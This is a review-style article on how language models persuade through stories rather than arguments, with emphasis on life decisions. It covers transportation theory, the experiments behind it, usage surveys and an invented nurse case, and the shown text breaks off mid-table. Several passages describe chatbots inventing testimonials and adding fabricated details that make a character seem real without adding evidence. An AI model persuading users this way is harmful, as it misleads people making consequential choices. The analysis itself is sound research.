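# Narrative persuasion by language models and its influence on life choices

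## Stories, arguments and advice from language models

Narrative persuasion means using a story to change what people believe, want or do. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it for decades, mostly with human-written stories in novels, films, health leaflets and advertisements. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can now write such stories on request. Many people also ask chatbots for advice about jobs, studies, money and relationships. A chatbot can answer with reasons and figures, a story about someone who faced the same choice, or a description of the user's possible future.

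It is not known whether AI advice affects people's decisions differently when it takes the form of a story rather than an argument. No known trial has randomly assigned people seeking life advice from an AI to receive stories or arguments and then followed their decisions. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of human-written stories, experiments with AI-written ones, and trials of AI advice that did not compare the two forms.

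### What counts as a story

A narrative, or story, is an account of particular characters and connected events over time. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, adds that the characters' goals and motives drive the events, which lead towards a conclusion that settles some question or conflict. An argument is a message that gives reasons, statistics or other evidence for a claim. Scholars long treated the two as opposites, with arguments as the means of persuasion and stories as entertainment. This view goes back to Aristotle's distinction between *logos* (reason) and *pathos* (emotion). Researchers now think both can persuade, partly because readers absorbed in a story, a state known as transportation, may raise fewer objections to it.

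A testimonial is a story told as the experience of the speaker or another real person, so the speaker is claiming that the events happened. A scenario is a story about what could happen, often with the reader as its main character. It can't be called false when it is told, but it can be more or less likely.

Some texts are hard to classify. "Maria is one of the 30% of nurses who leave within five years" names a person but recounts no events, and its persuasive force comes from the statistic, so it is an argument. A case study is a narrative because it recounts events in someone's life, even when its author offers it as evidence for a general claim. The most common confusion comes from calling any continuous prose "narrative" to distinguish it from tables and bullet points. An essay on teachers' pensions is continuous prose, but it has no characters or events, so it is not a narrative. An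 experiment that compared such an essay with a bulleted list would measure the effect of layout rather than the effect of narrative.

### A nurse asks whether to retrain

Take an invented case. A nurse of 29, tired of night shifts, asks a chatbot whether she should retrain as a teacher. Every person and every figure in the following answers is made up. The chatbot might give her an argument:

> About 70 of every 100 nurses who retrain as teachers are still teaching five years later. Six in ten of those who stay say they are happier at work than before. The course takes a year and costs £9,000, and a new teacher earns about £3,000 a year less than you do now. If night shifts are the main problem, a job in a day clinic would end them and wouldn't require a new qualification.

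It might tell her a story about another nurse:

> Ruth was a ward nurse until she was 31. One February, after her fourth night shift in a row, she sat in the hospital car park and could not remember whether she had eaten. She applied for teacher training that week. The first winter was hard, and she lived on her savings. Then a boy who had not opened his science book since September stayed behind to ask how a heart knows when to beat. Ruth has taught for six years and has never wanted to go back.

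Or it might write a scenario of her life in ten years:

> It is a Tuesday in May and you are 39. The alarm goes at half past six and you have slept all night, as you do every night now. In the second lesson a girl shows you the lung she has built from a bottle and two balloons. At half past four you pack up the marking and walk home while it is still light.

The argument has a high information density, meaning many fact-checkable claims in a short message. Its most useful claim is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among everyone who takes a given path. Here, 70 in 100 nurses who retrain are still teaching after five years. Combined with the satisfaction figure, this implies that 42 of those 100 are both still teaching and happier (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42).

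Ruth is one of those 42. A story about one of the 30 out of 100 who left teaching would have been just as easy to write and just as believable, and Ruth's story doesn't help the nurse judge which outcome is more likely for her. The scenario is even less help with this, because it skips the training year and assumes that the change worked. Still, both texts give her some idea of what the days might be like, which the figures leave out and which a person choosing an occupation has good reason to want.

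### What a language model changes

Advisers told stories long before chatbots existed. A careers service that wanted a testimonial from a nurse turned teacher had to find one, interview her and write up her account, which it then printed for everyone. A language model can invent such a testimonial in seconds at almost no cost. It can just as easily invent one from a nurse who regrets the move, so the supply of true examples no longer limits which story a reader meets.

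The model can also fit the story to the person. If the nurse has mentioned a mortgage, a partner who works weekends and a mother who taught, the model can give Ruth, the character in its story, all three. A leaflet or a film cannot do this, and a human adviser can do it only if they happen to know someone similar.

As the conversation continues, the nurse may ask how Ruth managed on less money, and the chatbot will say she took in a lodger or worked part-time on the ward. Each reply makes Ruth seem more real but adds no evidence, because the model makes up the new details just as it made up the old ones.

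An invented testimonial isn't based on anyone's experience. A real one is weak evidence, but it shows that at least one person made the choice and got the result described. People embellish too, and a friend who talks about one cousin's happy career change has probably forgotten another who went back to their old job. But the nurse can ask the friend for the cousin's phone number. She can check a chatbot's story in a similar way only if it comes from a real person's published account and the chatbot names the source.

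### How many people ask AI for personal advice

Estimates differ widely because researchers count different things, and even basic use is uncertain. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll from May 2026 in which 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of people in Britain who had ever used one was 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026.

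Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. That figure does not separate large decisions from small ones. Ipsos BVA asked a narrower question and found that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

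The survey that deals most directly with life choices is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It covers the 27% of American adult internet users who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one personal purpose on a list ranging from advice on life choices to amusement. Of this group, 39% had used AI to think about their career or education, 31% had used it to deal with major family issues, and 59% called it very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions. These figures suggest that about one in ten American adults online (27% × 39%) has used a chatbot to think about their career or education.

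It is less clear how often people ask language models for personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on reliance on AI advisers, 45% of the 121 participants said they asked chatbots about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. Such a small group of study participants is a poor guide to the population. Requests for advice seem to be increasing. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that questions such as whether to quit a job have become more frequent over time and are more common among younger people, based on 68,000 publicly available prompts and another 140,000 donated by only 52 people.

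Percentages from company records are much smaller because they are shares of conversations rather than of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users and kept those in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. About 6% qualified. Of these, 26% were about careers and 12% about relationships, so people asked what to do about their careers in roughly one conversation in 65. In 2025 Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", a category based on emotional and personal needs. The two categories are defined too differently to tell whether such conversations doubled.

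The percentages for conversations and for people are compatible, because many people can seek advice even if few conversations involve it. Someone who asks a chatbot about spreadsheets every day and about her career once a year would count as an advice-seeker in a survey, though almost none of her chats are about advice. Her one question about her career may still matter more to her than all the others.

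### Why life decisions are a special case

People who bring interpersonal questions to Claude are often "navigating transitional moments", such as a next career move, according to an Anthropic report quoted by Axios in *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). These decisions differ from most of the choices on which human or AI advisers earn their reputation.

Major life choices are rare, so people have few earlier attempts to learn from. Someone who follows bad restaurant tips finds out within the week and stops asking for them, whereas a nurse considering a move into teaching will change profession only once or twice in her life. The results also come slowly. She will know what teaching is like for her only after the course and a year or two in the classroom, and she will never see how the other path would have gone. Such choices are also hard to reverse. She could return to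 nursing, but she wouldn't recover the fees or the lost year's pay. A move abroad is often harder to undo, and having a child cannot be undone.

A story may therefore influence this decision more than it would a choice of restaurant, because it shows how a choice turned out before the person has an outcome of her own to compare it with. This is an inference from the nature of the decision, and nobody has measured the effect.

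The results of life choices are slow to appear, which is also a problem for researchers. If they follow people for only a few weeks, they can count how many sent off an application, but it is too early to judge whether applying was the right decision.

### How researchers measure persuasion

A researcher who wants to know whether Ruth's story persuades nurses can measure their attitudes, by asking them to rate retraining as an idea from 1 to 7; their intentions, by asking how likely they are to apply within a year; or their behaviour, by checking who applied. Attitudes are the easiest to measure but the least closely tied to the decision, since many people who come to like an idea, or even intend to act on it, never act on it.

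The usual measure of a difference in ratings is the standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If nurses who read Ruth's story rate retraining at 4.6 on average, nurses who read nothing rate it at 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.6 (these figures are also invented), then *d* = (4.6 − 4.2) / 1.6 = 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 means that the average reader of the story rates retraining higher than about 60% of the nurses who read nothing.

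For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers compare shares, and the same result can look quite different depending on how they express it. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later reported following its advice, against 59.5% of a control group who had chatted with one about hobbies. The first share is 16 percentage points higher, or 27% higher in relative terms (75.6 / 59.5 = 1.27). Researchers can also compare the groups' odds, meaning the share who followed the advice divided by the share who did not. The odds were about 3.1 (75.6 / 24.4) among those who discussed a problem and about 1.5 (59.5 / 40.5) in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.1, which does not mean that twice as many people followed the advice.

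The same figures show why a control group is necessary. Without one, a reader would attribute the whole 75.6% to the advice sessions. People who ask whether to change career are often leaning towards it already, and some would have gone ahead whatever the chatbot wrote. Chat records cannot show whether the advice changed a person's decision, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own data, because they do not show what the person would have done without it.

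Even a comparison between two groups can mislead if the groups differed at the outset. In a 2018 experiment, Nera, Pantazi and Klein showed people an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy. One group answered questions about conspiracy beliefs before watching and the other after. The researchers expected stronger beliefs in the group that had already seen the episode but did not find them. In one of their two studies, the group that had not yet watched agreed slightly more with two of the beliefs. Adornetti objects that the researchers did not measure both groups' beliefs at the outset, so an initial difference may have hidden an effect. She would question both groups before and after and give the control group a story without a conspiracy. Random assignment evens out initial differences on average, which mostly meets her objection in a large sample. In a small sample, the earlier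 measurement helps, but it may alert participants to what the study is about.

The choice of control group also determines which question a study can answer. Comparing people who read a story with people who receive no message tests whether the story persuades. To learn whether it persuades *because* it is a story, researchers have to compare it with an argument that has the same facts and conclusion. The two answers to the nurse would not allow that comparison, because the argument warns her about lower pay and mentions the day clinic, and Ruth's story leaves both out.

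## How a story can change a belief: transportation and resistance

The story of Ruth, the fictional nurse who became a teacher, contains no figures and no argument for retraining. If it still makes teaching look more attractive, something other than weighing reasons has changed the reader's view. The leading explanation is transportation, a state in which the reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery are focused on the story's events. Researchers have tested some parts of this explanation much more thoroughly than others.

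### Reading as travel

The psychologist Richard Gerrig introduced the idea of transportation in 1993 by comparing reading to a journey. The reader travels some distance from her own world, loses access to parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000) developed a way to measure this in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They proposed that an absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room or think of facts that contradict the story. While the nurse pictures the boy who asks how a heart knows when to beat, she is not thinking about the colleague who tried teaching and came back within a year.

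They suggested three ways this could change a belief. The reader may raise fewer objections. The events may feel like something she has lived through, and people form strong attitudes from their own experience. She may also come to like the characters and give more weight to what they believe and do.

Most persuasion researchers at the time worked with theories of argument. In the best known, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, the effect of a message depends on how much thought a person gives it. If she has the motive and ability to think about it, she weighs the arguments, and only strong ones persuade her. Otherwise she relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Weighing an argument means testing each claim against what she already knows, whereas transportation draws her attention into the story and away from everything else. A nurse who cares about the decision will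 ask where the chatbot got its 70 in 100, but if she is equally engrossed in the story of Ruth's first winter, she may question it less.

To test whether transportation differs from scrutinising arguments, Green and Brock measured how much their readers enjoyed thinking, a trait that predicts such scrutiny. It barely correlated with transportation (0.09) and did not predict what people believed after reading. Some later studies found that people who enjoy thinking become more absorbed in written stories, so the trait does not seem to protect against absorption.

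In 2002 the same two psychologists restated the theory as the transportation-imagery model, which has five postulates. The first limits the theory to texts that tell a story, evoke images and bear on something the reader believes. According to the second, such a text persuades to the extent that absorption makes its images vivid. The other three concern what makes absorption more likely: traits of the reader, such as skill at forming mental images; qualities of the text, such as craftsmanship; and the medium or setting. The psychologists expected reading to absorb people more than film does, because readers supply the pictures themselves. Experiments comparing reading with film have since given mixed results.

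### The scale and the first experiments

The transportation scale has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7 after reading, so totals run from 15 to 105. One is "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." Agreeing with another, "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative," lowers the score. Others cover emotion, and four cover how vividly the reader pictured particular characters. Two items fit poorly with the rest because they are about whether the events are relevant to the reader's everyday life and whether they have changed it. A person who agrees with those is already reporting some influence, which could inflate the link between transportation and persuasion.

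Green and Brock used a true story from a doctor's book about dying. In it, a student takes her little sister, Katie, to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The story implies, without stating, that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need supervision. When they rewrote the plot so that a clown blowing bubbles gave Katie a fit of giggles instead, the average transportation score fell from 74 to 62.

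In the first experiment, 97 students read the murder story, and the researchers compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed readers rated violence about 0.4 standard deviations more likely. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients by a similar margin, though that difference just missed statistical significance. Differences in broader beliefs, such as whether the world is just, were unreliable in this experiment but significant when the researchers combined it with two others that used the same story.

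To test whether people who already feared violence found the story more gripping, the researchers asked another 50 students for their views five to nine weeks before they read it. Those earlier views did not predict transportation, and the more absorbed readers changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. This makes reverse causation less likely, but the absorbed readers may still have differed from the others in some unmeasured way.

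A better test would change how absorbed people are and see whether their beliefs change too, but this proved difficult. In the second experiment, with 69 students, some had to imagine themselves as the older sister, as an actor would, and others had to look for words too hard for a fourth grader (aged nine or ten). Transportation scores averaged 74 for the students who imagined themselves as the sister, 65 for those who looked for hard words, and 71 for those who simply read the story, and these differences could have been due to chance. Several students looking for hard words said they got caught up in the story and forgot their task. In a third experiment, with 274 students, the acting instruction again made no difference.

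For the fourth experiment the researchers chose a less gripping story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice, refuse to kill each other and are rescued. This time the word hunt worked:

| Group | Transportation (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's ideas about loyalty and friendship (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the story normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
| Read it while looking for hard words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
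| Read an unrelated story or none | not applicable | 4.50 |

Normal readers ended up 0.36 points above the control groups and word-hunters only 0.15, so the distraction removed more than half of the story's effect. But the word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the story. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for scores on a true-or-false test of the plot, though it remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension. The causal evidence in the founding paper comes from this one experiment, which reduced transportation by giving readers something else to do.

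### Fact, fiction or dream

In all four experiments, Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was true and others that it was fiction. They presented the murder as an Ohio newspaper report or a magazine short story, and in the third experiment also as a doctor's dream. The label made no difference to transportation and, in the full samples, no significant difference to beliefs.

In the first experiment, 32 of 95 readers could not correctly say afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction, and in the third, 91 of 269 got it wrong, so readers may have ignored the label. Among those who remembered correctly, there were a few differences, but in opposite directions. Fiction had the stronger effect on beliefs about violence in the first experiment, and the newspaper report had the stronger effect on two other beliefs in the second. In the fourth experiment, the researchers made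 readers circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started. Only 11 of 165 gave a wrong answer or none at the end, and the two labels still produced the same beliefs.

*Narrative Transportation*, a review by Green and Appel (2024), reports that later studies mostly agree that labeling a story as fact or fiction doesn't affect how transported readers are. However, people expect factual stories to be more useful and trustworthy, and in one set of studies some readers examined the arguments in a story more critically when they thought it was true.

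A chatbot that admits Ruth is invented may therefore not undo her effect. The experiments don't settle this, because a magazine story about a murder differs from a testimonial that an adviser offers as a reason to change jobs, and a nurse who had believed Ruth was real might feel cheated. Telling her that Ruth is unusual may not help much either. In a 1999 experiment that Green and Appel describe, Strange and Leung told some readers that a story about a student leaving high school was not a typical case. The story still influenced their beliefs about why students drop out, which is the kind of mistake that a base rate should prevent.

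### How strong the link is

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) is the largest summary of this research, combining 132 results from 76 articles. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Transportation correlated at 0.57 with feelings that fit the story, 0.44 with attitudes, 0.31 with intentions and 0.26 with beliefs. Its correlation with critical thoughts was −0.20, so people who were more absorbed tended to report somewhat fewer of them. There was too little data to estimate a correlation with behaviour.

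A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in transportation account for about 7% of the variation in beliefs (0.26 squared). The correlations also depend on the questionnaire. Across outcomes, they averaged 0.34 in studies using Green and Brock's scale and 0.56 in studies using other scales. Van Laer and colleagues suspect that answering cheerfully worded questions about feelings first put people in a good mood and inflated their later answers.

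These correlations compare people who were more and less absorbed, so they don't show how much a story changes anyone's mind. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Braddock and Dillard pooled studies that compared people who had been exposed to a story with people who had not. The correlations between exposure and agreement with the story were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, the last from only five studies. With groups of equal size, 0.17 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.35, which is between small and medium. So stories persuade people on average, but less than the strong link between absorption and feeling might suggest.

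### From attention to belief

According to transportation theory, a story changes a belief in steps. The reader pays attention to the story, pictures it, feels something, perhaps takes a character's side, objects less, and ends up with a changed belief. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

Researchers have had the most success manipulating attention, mainly by reducing it. Hamby and colleagues (2017) had people count how often a certain number appeared on the screen while they read, which lowered transportation. People who started counting only after the story had ended were as absorbed as those who never counted. Zwarun and Hall (2012) got a similar result with background noise and pop-up messages. But less absorption does not always mean less persuasion. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, list the noise experiment among those that manipulated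 transportation without a matching effect on persuasion.

Absorbed people also stay more connected to the real world than Gerrig's comparison implies. Tchernev and colleagues (2023) asked people to report their attention continuously during a story and found that the more absorbed ones thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel now say that transportation rises and falls, and that transported people connect a story's events to their own memories. A nurse reading about Ruth's night shift would presumably think of her own. Whether this makes her more critical or more convinced may depend on which memory comes to mind.

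There is less direct evidence on mental imagery. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2013), people who had practised imagining sights, sounds, smells and touch became more absorbed in a story and behaved more helpfully afterwards than people told to read for leisure. Few experiments in this field have shown an effect on behaviour. The ability to form images also matters, but researchers have usually measured it rather than changed it. Isberner and colleagues found that people who reported weak mental imagery were more absorbed by film clips than by texts of the same scenes (5.3 against 4.2 out of 7), while people with vivid imagery were about equally absorbed by both.

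Emotion has the strongest correlation with transportation, partly because the scale used to measure transportation asks about emotion. Appel and Richter (2010) found that a more emotional version of a story had a greater persuasive advantage over a less emotional one among readers who seek out strong feelings, and transportation accounted for part of this difference. The experiment varied the story's emotional content but not the readers' taste for emotion, so the evidence for the role of that taste is correlational.

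In the brain-scanning study *Functional Brain Connectivity During Narrative Processing Relates to Transportation and Story Influence*, Vaccaro, Scott and colleagues (2021) played 36 people two podcast stories, one in which a young person dies of cancer and one about hitchhiking. Listeners who were more absorbed in the cancer story were more willing to donate five dollars to cancer research (a correlation of 0.43). But they were also more willing to sign a petition about the dangers of hitchhiking (0.38), which was unrelated to the cancer story. Absorption in the hitchhiking story predicted neither. The correlations may therefore reflect that some people give high ratings to everything, or are generous and easily moved, rather than an effect of the story.

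Identification means taking on a character's perspective and goals and feeling with them. Writers can increase it by telling the story from that character's point of view, and Green and Appel cite several experiments in which identification helped explain a change in attitudes. Similarity between reader and character increases it only slightly. They also cite a 2023 meta-analysis which found that psychological similarity has more effect than objective similarity. If so, a chatbot may gain little by giving Ruth the same mortgage as the nurse, and more by giving her the same worry about leaving her patients. This is an inference from studies of ready-made characters.

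### Strong protagonists and a sense of control

Isberner and colleagues tested transportation and identification together on people's beliefs about how much they control what happens to them, which are closer to life choices than beliefs about the safety of malls. In their first experiment, 77 people read or watched three excerpts from Disney stories, with either heroines who stand up for themselves, such as Pocahontas, or passive ones, such as Cinderella. At least a week before, they had all rated their ability to cope with difficulties on a 7-point scale. Among highly absorbed people, that rating rose by 0.33 after the strong heroines and fell by 0.05 after the passive ones. Among less absorbed people, the type of heroine made no significant difference. But the test of whether absorption altered the effect of the heroines narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), and identification did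 not reliably alter it.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how absorbed people were while keeping the story the same. All 56 participants watched *The Butterfly Circus*, a short film about a man born without arms or legs who becomes a circus star, but half first read a glowing review and half a bad one. Those who read the good review scored higher on transportation (6.0 against 5.4 out of 7) and identification (5.5 against 4.6 out of 7). Their belief that they control their own lives also rose more, by 0.28 on a 6-point scale against 0.06 for the others. The groups did not differ in a closely related belief, confidence in coping with difficulties, but the researchers suggest that the 4-point scale used to measure it may have been too coarse.

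This is better evidence of cause than most because the researchers assigned the reviews at random. But it can't separate the two mechanisms, since the review affected both, and people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other (a correlation of 0.76). A review that praises a story as moving may also change how people respond to its message without making them more absorbed in the story. The researchers measured control beliefs immediately after the film, so we don't know whether anyone later applied for a job or left one.

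### Why a story may meet less resistance

People resist persuasion in several ways. They may counterargue, thinking of objections to a message as they read or hear it. They may feel reactance, the urge to push back when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Or they may avoid the message. A smoker might dispute a leaflet's figures, resent being told to quit, or throw the leaflet away unread.

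Several researchers have explained why stories might bypass these defences. In 2002, Slater and Rouner extended the elaboration likelihood model to stories and argued that absorption in a story and identification with its characters leave little room for critical thought. They expected this to work best when the plot is appealing, the production is good and the persuasive message is unobtrusive. Dal Cin, Zanna and Fong made a similar case about counterarguing in 2004. A story also offers less to argue with, since it often implies its point without stating it. The nurse can dispute the claim that "most people who retrain are happier" more easily than an account of Ruth walking into a classroom one winter.

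Moyer-Gusé's (2008) entertainment overcoming resistance model links specific story features to specific kinds of resistance. Reactance should be weaker when a character shows the consequences of a choice without anyone telling the audience what to do. Avoidance should be weaker because people enjoy stories and seek them out. Avoidance matters less in a chat, where the user has asked the question, but enjoyment may still determine whether she reads to the end.

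The first difficulty in testing these ideas was finding out whether readers counterargue at all. Researchers usually ask people to list their thoughts and then sort them into favourable and unfavourable. Green and Brock found that after reading the story of the murder in the mall, people wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against tighter supervision of patients. So in their second experiment they asked readers to go back through the text and circle every "false note", anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 passages on average and the more absorbed half 4.1. This fits the theory, but it is uncertain which causes which. Absorption may stop people noticing false notes, or false notes may stop people becoming absorbed. The sample was also too small to test whether fewer false notes led to more belief in the story's message.

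Experiments that vary the message are more informative. Ratcliff and Sun combined them in a 2020 meta-analysis covering counterarguing, anger, dismissal of the message and the sense of a threat to one's freedom. Green and Appel report that stories provoked less resistance than other kinds of message. They also describe an experiment in which adding pictures to a story about mental illness made readers more engaged and less inclined to counterargue. These studies show that stories can lower resistance, but not that lower resistance is what changes beliefs. Testing that would take an experiment that blocks or provokes objections while the story stays the same.

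Absorption and resistance can also rise together. Walter and colleagues (2017) presented a story promoting vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, either as a video or in print. The video absorbed people more but also provoked more reactance, which is resentment at being pushed to do something. Counterarguing helps the message when people object to a character rather than to the story, such as a smoker who defends smoking in an anti-smoking film.

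### A story that changed nothing

*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) reports two experiments that, when combined, gave strong evidence that watching *The X-Files*, a popular thriller, did not increase conspiracy beliefs. Participants answered questions about conspiracies either before or after watching. The first study showed 78 people a full 44-minute episode. The second showed 166 people the last eight minutes after a written recap.

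The second study also measured counterarguing, for instance by asking whether viewers had found the characters' theory ludicrous. Those who counterargued less agreed more with the conspiracy beliefs in the episode (a correlation of −0.43) and enjoyed it more (−0.55). The comparison of groups shows that the episode had not persuaded people, although these correlations alone could suggest that it had done so by reducing their counterarguing. People who already leaned towards such beliefs apparently found the plot more plausible and so liked it more. Many of the correlations between absorption and belief could have arisen in the same way.

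The result does not refute transportation theory, because Nera and colleagues did not use the transportation scale, and identification with the characters in the first study averaged only 3.6 out of 7. Perhaps the viewers were not absorbed enough. The characters also state their theory outright, and most viewers will already have had an opinion on secret world governments. Slater and colleagues had found something similar with other television dramas. An episode of *Law & Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for gay marriage. They thought the issue was too prominent at the time for a film to change people's views easily.

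### When the aim is obvious

Slater and Rouner's advice to keep the message unobtrusive suggests that a story should fail to persuade once the audience sees its purpose. Van Laer and colleagues similarly propose that people become less absorbed in a story once they notice a profit motive, but they did not test this. The idea draws on persuasion knowledge, marketing researchers' term for what people know about the motives and tactics of those who try to persuade them.

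The evidence on health stories goes against the prediction that people resist when a story is obviously meant to persuade them. Ratcliff and Sun found that stories provoked less resistance even when their purpose was obvious, and a 2016 review by de Graaf and colleagues also concluded that an overt purpose does not prevent persuasion. Someone who watches a film about a man saved by his seatbelt knows that the makers want people to wear seatbelts, and she may not mind because she wants that too. These findings are a poor guide to how people would respond to an adviser who earns a commission on teacher-training courses, because the adviser's interests may differ from theirs.

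A forewarning tells people in advance that a message is meant to persuade them, rather than leaving them to work it out. Appel and colleagues studied warnings before advertisements that told stories. Green and Appel report that the warnings weakened the advertisements' effect, partly by reducing transportation and partly by making the stories seem corny. Viewers who find a story corny can resist it without forming a counterargument. A tired nurse might find Ruth's pupil and his question about the heart corny too, particularly after reading that a training college pays the chatbot's maker.

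So people can recognise a persuasive purpose without resisting it, and a warning can still help them to resist. Resistance seems to depend on whether they keep the purpose in mind while reading and whether they share it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the health stories and advertisements differed in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle whether it is right.

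### When the reader knows the subject

Knowing a story's subject makes the story easier for readers to picture, though it may also help them resist it. Someone who has worked in a school can check Ruth's classroom against real ones and remember what the story leaves out. In Green's 2004 experiment, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. Readers with gay friends or relatives, or with knowledge of fraternity life, were more absorbed than others, and more absorbed readers also found the story more realistic. Across the studies that van Laer and colleagues combined, familiarity with a story's topic or genre correlated with transportation at 0.21.

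Whether a reader's own experience agrees with the story probably matters more than how much experience she has. Memories that agree with the story can strengthen its message, but Green and Appel expect a reader whose memories contradict it to turn critical and stop being absorbed. Obvious mistakes have a similar effect. In experiments, readers found stories set in the past less realistic and engaged with them less when the stories included modern technology. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people may also examine a story more carefully when it bears on their own lives, which could explain why transportation is only weakly linked to fewer critical thoughts. If they are right, results from students reading about a stranded boy would overstate how uncritically someone reads about a career she might take up.

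The nurse can check only half of Ruth's story against her own experience. She knows night shifts, the car park and the tiredness, so she can tell at once whether the chatbot has them right. She has never taught, so she can't judge the classroom in the same way. If the chatbot describes the ward accurately, she may therefore trust its account of teaching too, although no experiment has yet separated the effects of a story's familiar and unfamiliar parts.

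## Do stories persuade more than arguments?

A story can persuade people and still persuade them less than an argument would have. Many of the experiments behind transportation theory did not compare the story with an argument, so they don't show whether Ruth's story would persuade the nurse more than the figure of 70 in 100. Researchers have compared the two directly for decades using human-written messages, and a few teams have recently done so with messages written by language models.

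### Human-written stories and statistics

In 1997 Allen and Preiss pooled experiments comparing stories with statistical evidence and found that the statistics were slightly more persuasive on average. In 2015 Shen and colleagues reviewed research on stories in health communication and found a small persuasive effect. Audio and video stories had a reliable effect, but printed ones, which are closest to what a chatbot writes, did not.

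Zebregs and colleagues, also in 2015, separated the results by what researchers had measured. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The nurse's case suggests why this might happen. The figure of 70 in 100 should change what she believes about her chances, but Ruth's story may do more to make her fill in the application form. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which worked better, depending on whether they asked only about her beliefs or only about her plans.

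Whether stories persuade more also depends on the subject. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that statistics persuaded more when people were not emotionally involved, while anecdotes persuaded more when people were, for instance because a threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome would affect them personally. The nurse is deciding about her own life, so a story might have an advantage with her that it would not have in a debate about rail policy.

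Most of these studies measured persuasion right after people read the message. In a 2020 review, Oschatz and Marker pooled the smaller number that measured it again later. Other researchers cite the review as evidence that stories have more lasting effects. If they do, that matters for life choices, because people may take months to decide.

### Stories in online debates

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their mind with a delta symbol. People in laboratory experiments have rarely asked for their minds to be changed. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, studied about a million comments posted on the forum between 2013 and 2015. Users awarded 11,643 deltas, or about one for every 87 comments.

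One exchange quoted in the paper comes close to life advice. A user complains that "be yourself" is useless advice before a date. In a testimonial that earned a delta, another user replies that they used to act like the person they thought each date wanted, and stopped only after their parents, some friends and finally a date told them to be themselves.

Across the forum ChangeMyView, the success of stories is less obvious. Earlier analyses by Nabhani's group and another led by Antoniak found no strong link between telling a story and changing the poster's mind. Nabhani and colleagues suspected that labelling each text as a story or not was too crude. Seven students who labelled 620 posts and comments often disagreed about which contained a story (agreement of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and some were consistently stricter than others. The researchers therefore treated storytelling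 as a matter of degree, using ratings from 1 to 5 for features such as suspense, surprise and how clearly a character drives the events.

Even with better measurement, the main problem remains that people on the forum choose when to tell a story. They are more likely to have one about dating than about corporation tax, and posters may be more willing to change their minds about dating. People who tell good stories may also be good at arguing. So even a strong correlation between storytelling and deltas would not show that the same writer would have failed with an argument.

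### Eight ways for a chatbot to persuade

Random assignment removes that problem. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three randomized experiments that collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. One statement was that the UK should lift the two-child cap on benefits. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had conversations that were not meant to persuade them.

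The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly gave it one of eight instructions on how to do so. The table shows how much more or less persuasive the models were with each instruction than with the basic one, averaged over four rounds of conversations (the first experiment had two). It also shows information density, counted per conversation.

| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points out of 100) | Claims per conversation (lowest and highest round) |
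|---|---|---|
| Information: lead with facts, figures and studies | +2.29 | 8.0 to 21.8 |
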